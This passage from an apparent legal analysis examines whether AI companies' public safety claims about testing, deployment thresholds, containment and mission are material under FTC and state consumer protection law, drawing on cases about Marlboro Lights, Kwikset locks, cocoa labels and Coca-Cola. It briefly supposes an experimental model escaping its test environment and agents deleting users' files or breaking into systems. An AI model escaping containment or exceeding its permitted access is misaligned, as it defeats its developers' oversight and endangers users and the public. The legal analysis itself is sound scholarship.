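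The test is objective. The buyers did not have to prove that they had relied on the word "Lights", or that Philip Morris knew the claim was false or meant to deceive. Their personal reasons for choosing the brand were also irrelevant. The dissenting judges objected to including smokers who had received less tar, but agreed that buyers could challenge the marketing.

The Massachusetts test depends on whether a claim could change what buyers do, while the California test depends on whether buyers would consider it important. A survey in which most subscribers called safety testing important would therefore be strong evidence in California, but in Massachusetts a company could answer that the same people would have subscribed anyway. Still, the Massachusetts court in *Aspinall* did not require sales data. When Philip Morris pointed out that Marlboro Lights had always cost the same as regular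 Marlboros, the court replied that logically a truly safer cigarette would be worth more. That reasoning applies poorly to safeguards against biological weapons, because they mainly protect people other than the buyer, whereas a safer cigarette benefits the smoker herself.

The court explained "act differently" as being enticed to buy the product. Read strictly, that explanation would exclude a customer who was misled only into giving an AI agent more access. But the phrase "act differently" is broad enough to cover her, and so is the FTC's definition.

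In March 2026, the Massachusetts Appeals Court protected the lower standard in another case against Philip Morris. *Consumer protection* (Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly, 2026) reports that the trial judge had in effect told jurors they could not find the company liable under chapter 93A unless they also found fraud. The Appeals Court set aside the chapter 93A part of the judgment. That claim went to the jury only because both sides asked; ordinarily a judge can decide it.

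New York's main consumer protection statute, section 349 of the General Business Law, prohibits deceptive acts and practices without defining them. The state's highest court set out the test in *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995). Two union pension funds complained that a bank had not told them it would pay no interest on the part of their deposits above $100,000. The court held that the conduct must be misleading "in a material way", and judged this by its likely effect on a reasonable consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It later confirmed that the plaintiff does not have to prove reliance.

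Lawyers usually shorten New York's standard to "materially misleading". A statement must be both misleading and material, but the court in *Oswego* said little about what makes a misleading statement material. In *Bildstein v. MasterCard* (2004), a federal trial court used the FTC's definition, which it took from the Novartis decision on back pain pills. On that reading, New York's standard is close to the FTC's.

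New York judges can decide the issue as a question of law or of fact, depending on the case. That gives an AI company a chance to end a weak case early, particularly one based only on the mission claim.

### The District of Columbia

The District of Columbia is not a state, but it has its own consumer protection statute and attorney general. The Code of the District of Columbia, in *§ 28–3904. Unfair or deceptive trade practices*, prohibits a long list of practices, whether or not they mislead or harm anyone. Some provisions include the word "material". For example, a company may not misrepresent a material fact in a way that tends to mislead, or omit one if the omission tends to mislead.

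Other provisions do not include the word "material". They prohibit a company from representing that its services have "characteristics" or "benefits" that they lack, or that they are of a particular standard or quality when they are of another. Plaintiffs can sue under both kinds of provision at once. In a case before the D.C. Court of Appeals (2020), a patient did so because a hospital had not told her that a trainee might perform part of her surgery.

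The difference in wording supports an argument that a false claim about a product's characteristics is unlawful even if it is immaterial, though a court could decide that the statute doesn't cover trivial falsehoods. The argument applies much better to claims about safeguards built into a model on sale, which are arguably a characteristic of the service, than to the containment claim.

Where the statute does require materiality, the District defines it unusually broadly. In *Saucier v. Countrywide Home Loans* (2013), condominium buyers complained that their lenders had not disclosed that the loans broke federal guidelines. The D.C. Court of Appeals took its definition from the Restatement of Torts. Under that definition, a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, which is the California test, or if the seller knows or has reason to know that this particular buyer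 considers it important, even though a reasonable person would not. The court also drew on Maryland law, under which an omission is material if a significant number of unsophisticated consumers would find the information important.

The District's courts have also accepted fairly thin evidence of materiality at the start of a case. Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued Coca-Cola for presenting itself as environmentally responsible while producing 2.9 million metric tons of plastic waste a year. In *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company*, Judge Deahl (2024) wrote that surveys were enough to support the allegation that consumers cared. In one survey, 47 percent of respondents said they wanted to do business with environmentally conscious retailers.

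This case is the most encouraging of those discussed here for someone challenging a catastrophic-risk safety claim. Ocean plastic harms everyone, and people who drink Coke are no more exposed to it than people who don't. The court readily treated such a harm as material. But it was deciding only whether the suit could proceed, so it assumed that Earth Island's allegations were true. The 47 percent figure, like the survey figures in Kraft, is also only indirect evidence of what people buy.

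The court was also reluctant to dismiss grand corporate language as puffery. Deahl wrote that consumers might ignore Coca-Cola's statements as "vacuous corporate jargon", but that whoever decides the facts should determine this except in rare cases. OpenAI's statement that alignment is central to its mission would therefore have a better chance of reaching trial in the District than in most other places.

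A suit can also run for years before a court rules on materiality. The District sued Facebook in 2018, after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of its users. The District alleged, among other things, that Facebook gave a false impression that it policed outside apps strictly, when its policies stated only that it could audit them. The trial judge did not reach materiality and ruled for Facebook because the company had never guaranteed how it would investigate. In *District of Columbia v. Facebook, Inc.* (Shanker, 2025), the appeals court sent the case back and held that for unintentional misrepresentations the District has to show only that its case is more likely true than not. MLex's *DC judge allows District's witness to testify in Cambridge Analytica suit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the two sides were still disputing whether the District's privacy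 expert could testify, and that the judge allowed it. An AI company with a heavily hedged safety framework would probably start with Facebook's defense, that it never promised what the plaintiff says it did.

### Florida, Arizona and the FTC's presumptions

Florida's statute is the closest to federal law. It gives great weight to the FTC's interpretations and treats a breach of the FTC's standards of deception as a violation of state law. The Florida Supreme Court has described deception as a practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer "to the consumer's detriment". That wording omits the word "material", but the FTC regards injury and materiality as the same concept, so the two tests should usually give the same result. Of the three attorneys general suing OpenAI, Florida's has the strongest basis for arguing that an express safety claim is presumptively material.

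The Arizona Consumer Fraud Act prohibits deception, misrepresentation and false promises in connection with a sale or advertisement. It also prohibits the "concealment, suppression or omission of any material fact" if the seller intends others to rely on it. Because "material" appears only in the part about omissions, the state can argue that it need not prove materiality for a false statement. A company could answer that Arizona courts may use the FTC's interpretations as a guide, and that the FTC requires materiality for both. If a court followed the FTC, the state would have to show that a false statement was material, but it could use the FTC's presumption of materiality to help do so.

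Massachusetts and the District also direct their courts to the FTC's interpretations. MCLE's *Ch. 93A Rights and Remedies* (2022), a guide for lawyers, says that Massachusetts courts follow these interpretations as guidance without being strictly bound by them. Courts in the District give them "due consideration and weight". Neither instruction settles whether a court must adopt the FTC's presumptions along with its definition of deception. The courts in *Aspinall* and *Earth Island* did not use the presumptions. The *Aspinall* court relied on the nature of the product, and the *Earth Island* court relied on surveys. California and New York have no comparable instruction in their main statutes, so a plaintiff there can cite the presumptions only as persuasive authority.

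| Jurisdiction | What counts as material | FTC presumptions | Who decides | Must the government prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A reasonable person would attach importance to it | Persuasive only | Judge, as a question of fact | Unsettled |
| New York | Likely to affect a reasonable consumer's choice or conduct | Persuasive only | Judge or jury, depending on the case | Yes |
| Massachusetts | Could lead a reasonable consumer to act differently | Available as guidance | Usually a judge | Yes, as part of deception |
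| District of Columbia | Important to a reasonable person, or known to be important to this buyer | Entitled to weight | Generally a jury | Under some provisions |
| Florida | The FTC's definition | Entitled to great weight | Generally a question of fact | Probably |
| Arizona | No definition in the statute | Available as guidance | Not specified in the statute | For omissions; arguable for false statements |

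### A broken threshold claim in two jurisdictions

Suppose OpenAI releases a model with High capability in biology after its own reviewers have concluded that the safeguards are inadequate. The company's website still carries the threshold claim, a promise not to deploy such models without adequate safeguards. The claim is now false, and the company cannot defend it as an honest opinion.

Suppose also that a woman wrote to OpenAI before subscribing to say that she would pay only if the company was keeping this promise, and an employee assured her that it was. When she sues, the company presents a well-run experiment in which ordinary buyers did not care about the promise and subscribed at the same rate whether or not they knew it had been broken. The court accepts the result.

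In Massachusetts she would probably lose her deception claim. The judge might begin with the FTC's presumption that an express claim is material, but the experiment would rebut that presumption. The judge would then have to decide whether the false statement could lead a reasonable consumer to act differently, and the evidence indicates that it could not. Her letter proves that the statement affected her own decision, but *Aspinall* makes a buyer's personal motives irrelevant.

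She could win in the District of Columbia on the same evidence. She would fail the first branch of the definition, because reasonable buyers in the experiment attached no importance to the promise. She would satisfy the second, because OpenAI knew from her letter that the promise was important to her. She would also have to show that the statement tended to mislead a reasonable consumer, which isn't difficult when a company denies doing something it has just done. The main legal uncertainty is that *Saucier*, which adopted the two-branch definition, was a case about omissions. The provision on misrepresentations also uses the word "material", so a court would probably give it the same meaning.

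Few subscribers write letters like that, and the District's attorney general would have more trouble using the second branch on behalf of the public. The best substitute for such letters would be the company's own market research. If that research identified customers who chose the product because of its safety promises, the company would have reason to know that the promises mattered to them, even if those customers were unusual.

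## Precedents on claims about how a product is made

A chatbot drafts the same letters whether or not its developer keeps dangerous experiments under control. In similar cases about door locks, chocolate and killer whales, buyers complained about facts that did not affect how the product worked. Most of these cases arose under California law, and their outcomes depended heavily on whether the company had made a false statement or had only failed to disclose a fact.

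### Locks "Made in U.S.A."

Between 1996 and 2000, Kwikset put "Made in U.S.A." or similar labels on more than two dozen lock products that contained screws or pins from Taiwan or latches partly assembled in Mexico. James Benson sued in 2000 and won at trial. The judge banned the labels and told Kwikset to let retailers return mislabeled stock, but refused to order refunds for people who had been using their locks "without other complaint".

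In 2004, during the appeals, California voters passed Proposition 64, which allows a private person to sue under the state's two main deception statutes only if she has "lost money or property". Benson and three other buyers then alleged that they would not have bought the locks without the label. An intermediate court held that this was not enough, because the buyers had received working locks for their money and their only injury was a frustrated "patriotic desire".

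In *Kwikset Corp. v. Super. Ct* (2011), the Supreme Court of California disagreed, writing that "labels matter" and that to some consumers "processes and places of origin matter." An observant Jew or Muslim cares whether food is kosher or halal, and a wine enthusiast may care where the grapes grew. A fiancée may want a conflict-free diamond so that her ring doesn't remind her of bloodshed. Other shoppers want goods made by union workers. People who prefer American locks may want to support domestic jobs, worry about labor conditions abroad, or be patriotic.

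The court reasoned that such buyers lose money. Suppose a woman pays $30 for a lock labeled as American. The lock she thinks she is getting must be worth more than $30 to her. If she would have refused it with an accurate label, the lock she got is worth less than $30 to her, and the false label has cost her the difference. She loses this money even if a court might consider the two locks equivalent. A counterfeit Rolex may keep perfect time, and nonkosher meat may be as nutritious as kosher meat, but the buyer has still paid for something she did not want.

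Kwikset's position implied that the label was not material to the bargain. The court answered that California's legislature had specifically outlawed false "Made in U.S.A." labels, which was good evidence that reasonable people attach importance to them. The court also said that Kwikset had used labels such as "All American Made & Proud Of It" because it had determined they might sway buyers. The FTC presumes that express claims are material for a similar reason.

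The court also quoted the second part of the Restatement's definition, so the subscriber whose letter could win her case in the District of Columbia might use the same argument in California.

The buyers also did not have to prove that American-made locks cost more. In a footnote, the court noted that rivals often charge the same price and use such claims to win customers from each other. If materiality required a price difference, consumers could never challenge a false claim in a market like that. So an AI company could not defend a false safety claim merely by showing that its subscription costs the same as a competitor's.

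Justice Chin dissented because the buyers had received locks that they did not allege were overpriced or defective, and he thought that simply paying for something is not the same as losing money. His objection concerned Proposition 64's limits on who may sue, which do not apply to public prosecutors. But it would matter in a private suit over AI, particularly one brought by people who use a chatbot without paying for it.

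*Kwikset* has limits as a precedent on materiality. The court was deciding only whether the suit could proceed, so it took the buyers' account of their motives as true. It also relied on a statute specifically covering the words on the label. Someone challenging a claim about AI containment would need a comparable sign from a legislature that the claim matters to buyers, or evidence about what buyers want.

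### Whether the label changed what people bought

Kong and Rao (2021), in *Do “Made in USA” Claims Matter?*, studied four brands that removed the claim from their packaging after FTC investigations. Weekly sales fell by 2 percent for Gorilla Glue, 6 percent for Loctite glues and nearly 20 percent for Tramontina cookware, according to Chicago Booth's *The ‘Made-in-USA’ Label Boosts Prices, but Just a Little*. The researchers found a declining trend for the fourth brand, Gorilla Tape.

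Kong and Rao also sold about 900 American-made screen protectors for phones and watches in eBay auctions, varying only whether the listing said they were made in America. Protectors with the claim sold for 7 cents more, a 28 percent premium on a very cheap item. In a follow-up survey, Republicans and conservatives were more likely to bid on the labeled protectors and said they did so to support American companies and workers.

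This is better evidence of materiality than the survey answers in Kraft, because it measures what people paid for the same product with and without the claim. Some bidders may have taken American origin as a sign of quality, though, so the premium may not reflect only a preference about production. The size of the premium is also a poor guide to more expensive goods. Rao doubted that buyers would pay close to 28 percent extra for an American laptop, and the same caution applies to an AI subscription.

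### Silence about child labor

Chocolate buyers went further than Kwikset's customers, arguing that a company must disclose unpleasant facts about how its product is made even if it has said nothing on the subject. Robert Hodsdon sued Mars because its labels did not disclose that child or slave labor might have produced the cocoa. He alleged that if he had known, he would not have bought the chocolate or would have paid less for it.

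He lost in *Hodsdon v. Mars, Inc* (Tashima, 2018), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The court did not find that buyers were indifferent to child labor. It assumed without deciding that the fact was material, and observed that many consumers now consider labor practices when they shop. Mars won because it had no duty to disclose. In California, an omission is deceptive only if it contradicts something the company has said or if the company was obliged to reveal the fact. Drawing on recent state decisions, the court set out three conditions for such an obligation:

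1. The omitted fact is material.
2. It concerns a defect that is central to the product's function.
3. The company owes the buyer special loyalty, has exclusive knowledge of the fact, actively conceals it, or has told only a misleading part of the story.

The state decisions concerned computers that corrupted their hard drives and laptops whose screens went dark. Those defects made the computers unusable, but chocolate made with child labor still works as chocolate. Hodsdon argued that he had no use for such chocolate. The court answered that a product's central function does not depend on "subjective preferences", and that some chocolate buyers are not concerned about labor practices. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in six related appeals, including *Dana v. Hershey* (2018) and one about cat food.

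Danell Tomasella brought similar suits against Nestlé, Mars and Hershey in Massachusetts. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled against her in *Tomasella v. Nestlé USA, Inc* (Torruella, 2020), following a 1984 FTC decision about tractors that could spray hot gasoline from the fuel cap. The FTC had recognized two kinds of deceptive omission. The first is a half-truth, where what the seller says misleads buyers because it leaves out a fact. The second is silence when the circumstances imply something false, as when a seller offers used goods that look new.

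The FTC calls any other silence a "pure omission" and generally does not treat it as deceptive. It reasoned that consumers might want to know a "literally infinite" number of facts, such as a canning company's policy on trade with Chile, and that no seller could predict them all or fit them into an advertisement. Tomasella argued that reasonable people assume their chocolate is made without child slavery. The court considered this a preconception that the companies had not created and did not have to correct.

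Animal-welfare suits have failed on similar grounds. Visitors to SeaWorld complained that it had not revealed how badly it treated its orcas. A trial judge dismissed their case because they had not alleged that they relied on any misstatement, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge tosses consumer suit claiming SeaWorld falsely asserts its whales are well-treated*. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2018, holding that the treatment of the whales did not concern "a central feature of the entertainment experience".

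### Silent and talkative AI companies

Under these precedents, an AI company that had published nothing about containment would have a good defense if an experimental model escaped. The escape would not stop the company's chatbot from working. A subscriber who had assumed the laboratory was secure would be in the same position as Tomasella. The FTC's presumption about omissions would not change this, because it concerns only materiality.

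In *Hodsdon*, the court limited its holding in favor of Mars to cases without "any affirmative misrepresentations". A company that promises monitoring its staff know has failed has made a false statement, so it cannot use Mars's defense. The case then depends on whether the promise was misleading and material, rather than on whether it concerns the product's central function.

Half-truths will probably cause more trouble than outright lies. A company might announce that it tested a model for cyber capabilities before release without mentioning that the model escaped its test environment. The announcement is true, but many readers would conclude that the test went well. The company's silence about the escape is no longer a pure omission, because the company chose to raise the subject.

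A company that stays silent about a hazard is also more open to legal claims when it sells agents. An agent that might delete its user's files or break into other systems arguably has a defect central to its function, because the customer is paying for it to act on her behalf. The *Hodsdon* court also left open whether a company must disclose a safety hazard that does not affect the product's central function. Neither point helps a customer much if the hazard comes from an experimental model she never uses.

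These rules give companies some reason to say less about safety, as Ohlhausen feared in *Nomi*. But they also protect companies that publish bad news. The *Hodsdon* court noted that information about Mars's efforts against labor abuses was publicly available on the company's website, as a California law required. Likewise, OpenAI's admission that its earlier monitoring missed some runs makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding the gap.

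### False claims about cocoa and orcas

Marie Falcone bought Nestlé chocolate chips and cocoa mix labeled with phrases such as "sustainably sourced" and "improving the lives of cocoa farmers". She alleges that the cocoa came from West African plantations that use child labor and contribute to deforestation. Unlike Hodsdon, she is suing over what the company said. A federal judge in the Southern District of California allowed her to represent other California buyers (*Falcone v. Nestle USA, Inc.*, 2024).

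Much of her evidence on materiality came from Nestlé's own files. Its baking division had analyzed what consumers wanted to know about its ingredients and listed deforestation and child labor among the issues for cocoa. One presentation cited research finding that sales of chocolate with sustainability claims grew 16 percent in 2017–18, compared with 5 percent for chocolate overall. In an email, marketing staff reported that 74 percent of recent buyers of baking staples said a certification such as Rainforest Alliance's would make them more likely to buy.

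The growth figures are weak evidence by themselves, because products with sustainability claims may have been newer or better advertised. But in the judge's view, Falcone could prove materiality either with consumer research showing that the claims were important to a reasonable buyer, or with company records showing that Nestlé had reason to know its customers considered them important.

Nestlé offered an expert's opinion that sustainability mattered less to shoppers than quality or "100% real chocolate". It also offered an eye-tracking study suggesting that most shoppers never noticed the claims, which were mainly on the back of the package. The judge left these arguments for trial but was not impressed by either. A claim needs only to be a substantial factor in a purchase, and the judge knew of no California law that requires it to be prominent. Nestlé's staff had also deliberately placed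 the claims on the same side as the cookie recipe.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the class by two votes to one in January 2026 (*Falcone v. Nestle USA, Inc*). The majority agreed that surveys and other consumer research could prove or disprove materiality for all the buyers at once. It did not decide whether the claims were material, and its ruling is not a binding precedent. In July the U.S. Supreme Court gave Nestlé until September 18, 2026 to ask for review.

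In dissent, Judge Clifton pointed out that Falcone had bought a Butterfinger bar after she learned of the allegations. He used this against her demand for a full refund, which assumed that the chocolate was worthless to every buyer who knew the truth. Her purchase is a good reason to be skeptical of people who say they would never buy from a company again, but it does not prove that the claims were immaterial, since a fact can influence people without controlling every purchase. The majority suggested that the trial judge consider measuring the price premium with a choice experiment.

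Other cocoa suits have depended on exact wording. Tushnet (2021), in *Mars and Quaker dodge chocolate/child slavery claims, but Starbucks doesn’t*, describes a case against three companies. The judge let the buyer proceed against Starbucks, which had called its cocoa "ethically sourced". The judge dismissed the claims against Quaker, which said its bars "support sustainably sourced cocoa" through a nonprofit, and against Mars, which displayed the Rainforest Alliance seal. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling for Mars in 2024, and JD Supra reports that it found the label would not mislead reasonable chocolate buyers. Meanwhile, a federal court in Illinois allowed a suit over Mondelez's "100% Sustainably Sourced Cocoa" to continue, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Is the Cocoa in Oreos "Sustainably" Sourced?*

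These rulings mainly concern whether the words were misleading, not whether buyers cared. The same is true of *Hill v. Roll*, a 2011 California appeal about a green drop on bottles of Fiji water. The court found that no reasonable person would read the drop as an outside group's environmental endorsement. Underhill and Cornwall (2011), lawyers whose practice includes consumer-protection cases, nevertheless cite the case as proof that some labels "just don't matter at all".

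In a later SeaWorld case, the plaintiffs did challenge specific statements. Kelly Nelson said she had read on the company's website that it did not separate orca calves from their mothers and that captive orcas lived about as long as wild ones. According to the Northern District of California, another plaintiff said the same statements had led him to buy a stuffed toy whale. The judge refused to end the case before trial. Proskauer's *Fishy Allegations* reports that, after a three-day trial on standing in 2020, he ruled that Nelson and a second visitor could not sue because he did not find their testimony credible. He therefore did not have to decide whether the treatment of orcas was material to visitors generally.

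### How far the analogy reaches

Of the examples in *Kwikset*, the conflict-free diamond is the closest to catastrophic risk. A conflict diamond looks the same as any other, and the people in danger are strangers to the buyer. The fiancée in the example does not want to have paid for violence. Her refusal to buy a conflict diamond will not end a war, but the court did not ask whether it would. An AI subscriber could likewise refuse to give money to a laboratory she considers reckless, whether or not her refusal changes anything there.

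The buyers in these cases had preferences that most people already understood, such as following religious dietary rules or avoiding products made with child slavery. Many AI subscribers, though, may never have heard of a safety framework, and few could say what a High capability threshold is. They may also doubt that the danger is real. Doubt among some buyers doesn't make a safety claim immaterial, since plenty of shoppers don't care where a lock was made, but a court would have less reason to assume that concern about catastrophic risk was widespread.

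A claim can influence buyers who don't understand it precisely. Researchers at Michigan State University found that many people misunderstand even accurate "Made in the USA" labels, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Research Reveals Many Consumers Misunderstand What ‘Made in the USA’ Labels* (2025). Yet Kong and Rao found that the label raises demand. An AI buyer who doesn't know what a sandbox is could also respond to the general message that a company keeps dangerous models contained.

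The chocolate cases help AI plaintiffs least in showing that a buyer saw the claim. Everyone in Falcone's class had bought a package with the claim printed on it, and the Ninth Circuit treated that as sufficient exposure. ChatGPT has no package on which buyers would see OpenAI's containment claim. A private plaintiff in California would probably have to convince a judge that she had read the claim and relied on it, which Nelson failed to do. The FTC and state attorneys general would not have to find a buyer who had read and relied on the claim.

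The testing claim fits the analogy best because it describes how the company checked the same model that the customer will use, much as a label describes the cocoa in a particular bar. The threshold claim fits nearly as well when a company releases a model without the promised safeguards, because the customer may then be using a product that the company said it would not sell. The mission claim is closer to Quaker's statement that it "supports" sustainable cocoa. The court granted a motion to dismiss the challenge to that statement.

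The containment claim only partly fits these precedents. Tainted cocoa ends up in the chocolate, but an experimental model that escapes may never become part of anything the subscriber uses. She is connected to it mainly because her payments help fund the laboratory. The diamond example supports treating that connection as enough, but the court offered it in passing, in a case about locks. A plaintiff would need evidence that AI buyers care about the research their money funds, and not only about the model they are paying for.

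## Whether claims aimed at policymakers or the public count

AI companies make many of their safety claims away from the point of sale, such as in testimony to legislators, pledges to governments, research posts and the safety frameworks that California now requires. A company sued over one of these claims could argue that it was not addressed to customers.

That reply conflates whether the statement reached buyers with whether it would affect their choices if it did. A confidential briefing for officials might contain falsehoods that would matter a great deal to customers, but it cannot deceive customers who never hear of it. A pledge on the evening news may reach millions of subscribers without changing what any of them buys.

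### How a statement to officials reaches buyers

The FTC's test for deception does not require an advertisement. The agency considers the overall impression a company gives, and a buyer can form that impression from a news story or a salesperson as easily as from a commercial. For example, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the release of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. A programmer who read the story learned something about the framework without reading the framework itself. The FTC would not have to show that what he learned led him to buy a subscription.

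A company is responsible for its own words, though, and not for a reporter's summary of them, even if the summary turns a hedged policy into a firm guarantee. The company would have a harder time disowning the exaggeration if its sales staff then sent the article to a prospective customer.

### The 2023 White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight principles for managing AI risks. The announcement emphasized that the pledges were voluntary, and some members of Congress called for enforceable rules. Four days later, the law-firm article *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could already enforce the pledges.

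The argument started from how public the pledges were. Senior officials from each company had affirmed them at the White House, and at least some of the companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can act when a company breaks a promise to consumers, including a promise to follow voluntary principles, whether it appeared in a privacy policy, a blog post or a "public forum". The agency had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programs for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

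The author conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway in their pledges. But the FTC asks what message an ordinary consumer would take from a statement, not how a contracts lawyer would read it. Some of the pledges were also fairly specific. The companies promised to test their systems internally and externally for a list of risks, and to report the systems' capabilities and limitations to users.

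This is a good argument that the pledges reached consumers, but a much weaker one that they were material, which the article does not discuss. A false claim to follow a privacy program misleads customers about what happens to their own data, while a broken promise to test for biological weapons puts customers and strangers equally at risk. The author also acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so courts have rarely examined the reasoning behind them. The pledge to report limitations to users would be the easiest to call material, because people need that information to use the product well.

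The FTC brought no case over the pledges before the administration changed in January 2025. Eight more companies had signed in September 2023, and Apple had signed in July 2024. President Biden had followed the first pledges with an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but this did not cancel the pledges, which were the companies' own promises. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored the 16 signatories on how far their public conduct matched their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because it may have done the work without publishing it.

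The companies said they intended the pledges to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A company accused of breaking one today might argue that California's SB 53 has replaced it, since that law also covers testing, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. The White House was probably thinking of federal rules, so the argument might fail. In any case, the pledges are now most useful as an early example of promises companies made to a government and then repeated to the public.

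### The audience the company had in mind

When a company testifies before a Senate committee, it wants to influence a law, and the senators are not choosing an AI product to buy. The FTC presumes that express claims are material because of how advertisers behave, and the company's defense is that this presumption should not apply to such testimony or to a document that a statute requires.

OpenAI could raise this defense more easily for its Frontier Governance Framework than for its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the Frontier Governance Framework shows how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements", so OpenAI could say that it wrote this document for regulators. But OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most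 serious risks, and it reports results under that framework when it launches a product, while customers are deciding whether to use it.

The FTC judges a statement aimed at a particular group from the standpoint of a reasonable member of that group. It wrote this rule for sellers who target buyers with unusual knowledge or vulnerabilities, and the rule does not permit a company to mislead its customers with a statement it first addressed to someone else. A company would therefore stretch the rule too far if it argued that chatbot subscribers' reactions are irrelevant because its statement was aimed at a Senate committee.

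Even if the choice of audience defeats the presumption, the FTC could still prove materiality with other evidence, such as the company's internal documents.

### The tobacco companies' public denials

Cigarette manufacturers spent decades making false statements outside their advertisements. In 1999 the federal government sued nine of them and two trade organizations under a racketeering statute, alleging a long scheme of mail and wire fraud. After a nine-month trial, the judge found that the defendants had lied about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes and secondhand smoke. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009).

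The scheme began with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in newspapers across the country in January 1954. In it, the companies argued that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, and they promoted no brand. They repeated the message for more than forty years in press releases, booklets and interviews. On television, a trade group's vice president compared dependence on nicotine to being a "news junkie". *Time* magazine printed deposition testimony in which Philip Morris's president said that cigarettes were addictive only if Gummi Bears were too.

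The companies argued on appeal that their health statements were not material. The D.C. Circuit replied that a statement is material to fraud if it would be "of importance to a reasonable person" making a decision about the matter or transaction. The government did not have to prove that anyone bought cigarettes because of the statements. The court added that the companies' continual denials of a link with cancer suggested that they considered the subject material.

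The companies also argued that their denials could not have mattered because the public already knew smoking was dangerous. The court answered that materiality depends on whether a reasonable person would consider the issue important, not on whether that person would believe the false statement. An AI company could therefore do little to contest materiality by showing that most people distrust what technology companies say about safety. That evidence would better support an argument that the statement misled nobody.

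In 1953 the heads of the leading cigarette manufacturers agreed that none would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than a rival's. Their shared denials of the risks were still material, because they could affect whether someone smoked at all. Likewise, a false assurance could persuade a buyer to start using AI agents, even if she accepts OpenAI's view that every major laboratory faces the same problem.

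The other part concerns secondhand smoke. The court held that a reasonable purchaser would consider its effects on "friends, family, and others who may be exposed", so a danger to other people can be material to the buyer. This is better authority for an AI plaintiff than the conflict-free diamond in *Kwikset*, because the court was affirming a judgment after a full trial. But the court stressed that the lies concerned "direct and significant consequences of smoking". A smoker produces the smoke herself and can protect the people near her by not smoking, while a ChatGPT subscriber has no comparable part in the escape of an experimental model.

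The precedent also involved deliberate lies to consumers. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, which the FTC does not have to prove. The court's test of importance, like California's, is somewhat easier to meet than the FTC's. The court said almost nothing about statements to governments. The trial judge had not counted six instances of testimony to Congress as acts of racketeering, and because so many other acts remained, the appeals court did not decide whether that was correct.

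### Coca-Cola's corporate website

The tobacco companies addressed smokers even when they were not advertising a brand. Coca-Cola's statements about plastic waste are closer to an AI company's safety posts, because Coca-Cola published them for anyone interested in its record. They appeared on its corporate website, in a 2019 sustainability report and on Twitter. It also signed a joint statement on the website of its trade group, the American Beverage Association.

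The trial judge dismissed Earth Island's suit in part because Coca-Cola's statements were "corporate communications" and did not appear on a label. He also thought they described the company's values rather than its goods or services. The District of Columbia's highest court reversed his decision. Judge Deahl wrote that a consumer curious about Coca-Cola's environmental record could plausibly come across the statements "through some casual Googling". Earth Island did not have to identify anyone who had seen them. Because Coke and the internet are both so common, the court considered it reasonable to treat the District's general public as the audience.

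On the separate question of effect, Deahl relied on the survey that Earth Island had cited and concluded that Coca-Cola's repeated statements "may affect those consumers' choices". In an AI case, the same two steps would require a safety post that an interested customer could find and evidence that a good number of customers cared about its subject. A plaintiff could not, however, combine lines from a dozen obscure documents into one message, because the court warned against relying on a combination of statements that no reasonable consumer would ever be likely to see together.

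Deahl also argued that the effort companies put into looking green strongly suggests that even their vague assurances affect consumers. This extends the FTC's reasoning about advertisers to a corporate website, where it is less persuasive for AI companies because they have other audiences for their safety image, including legislators, investors and the researchers they want to hire. If a company cultivates the image mainly for those audiences, its effort is poor evidence of what subscribers want.

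The District's statute made the case easier for Earth Island than it would be elsewhere. The statute defines goods and services to include every part of society's economic output, "at any stage" of the economic process. The court therefore treated how Coca-Cola makes its bottles and what happens to them after use as qualities of the product. Testing and training are stages in making an AI model, so safety claims about a model on sale would probably qualify, though claims about experimental models might not.

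The decision also applies to promises, such as Coca-Cola's goal of using 50 percent recycled material in its packaging by 2030. Missing a goal would not by itself make the statement a misrepresentation. But a company that announces a goal implies that it intends to take steps toward it, and Earth Island alleged that Coca-Cola had no such intention. If OpenAI promised to develop stronger containment and failed despite serious effort, the failure would not be enough for a deception claim under Deahl's reasoning. Customers would have a much better case if the company had never assigned anyone to the work.

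The First Amendment is a weak defense to these claims because it protects neither deliberate fraud nor misleading commercial speech. It is more likely to protect an honest error made while trying to influence the government.

### What drivers already knew about oil

Suits against oil companies over climate change raise similar problems. Massachusetts sued ExxonMobil in 2019 under chapter 93A, its consumer protection statute, alleging that the company had misled investors about climate risk and consumers about its products' effect on the climate. ExxonMobil asked for an early dismissal under a state law that protects people from lawsuits over their petitions to the government. The state's Supreme Judicial Court refused in *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp.* (2022) because that law does not apply to enforcement suits by the attorney general. The court let the case proceed without deciding whether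 drivers cared about what ExxonMobil had said.

A New York judge came closer to the subject in January 2025, when she dismissed New York City's consumer protection suit against ExxonMobil, Shell, BP and the industry's main trade association. The city had alleged that its residents cared about climate change when they made purchases, and that the companies misled them by not disclosing how fossil fuels contribute to it. The judge thought these allegations were inconsistent, because consumers who were that sensitive to the effect of fossil fuels on the climate already knew about it and so had not been misled by the companies' silence.

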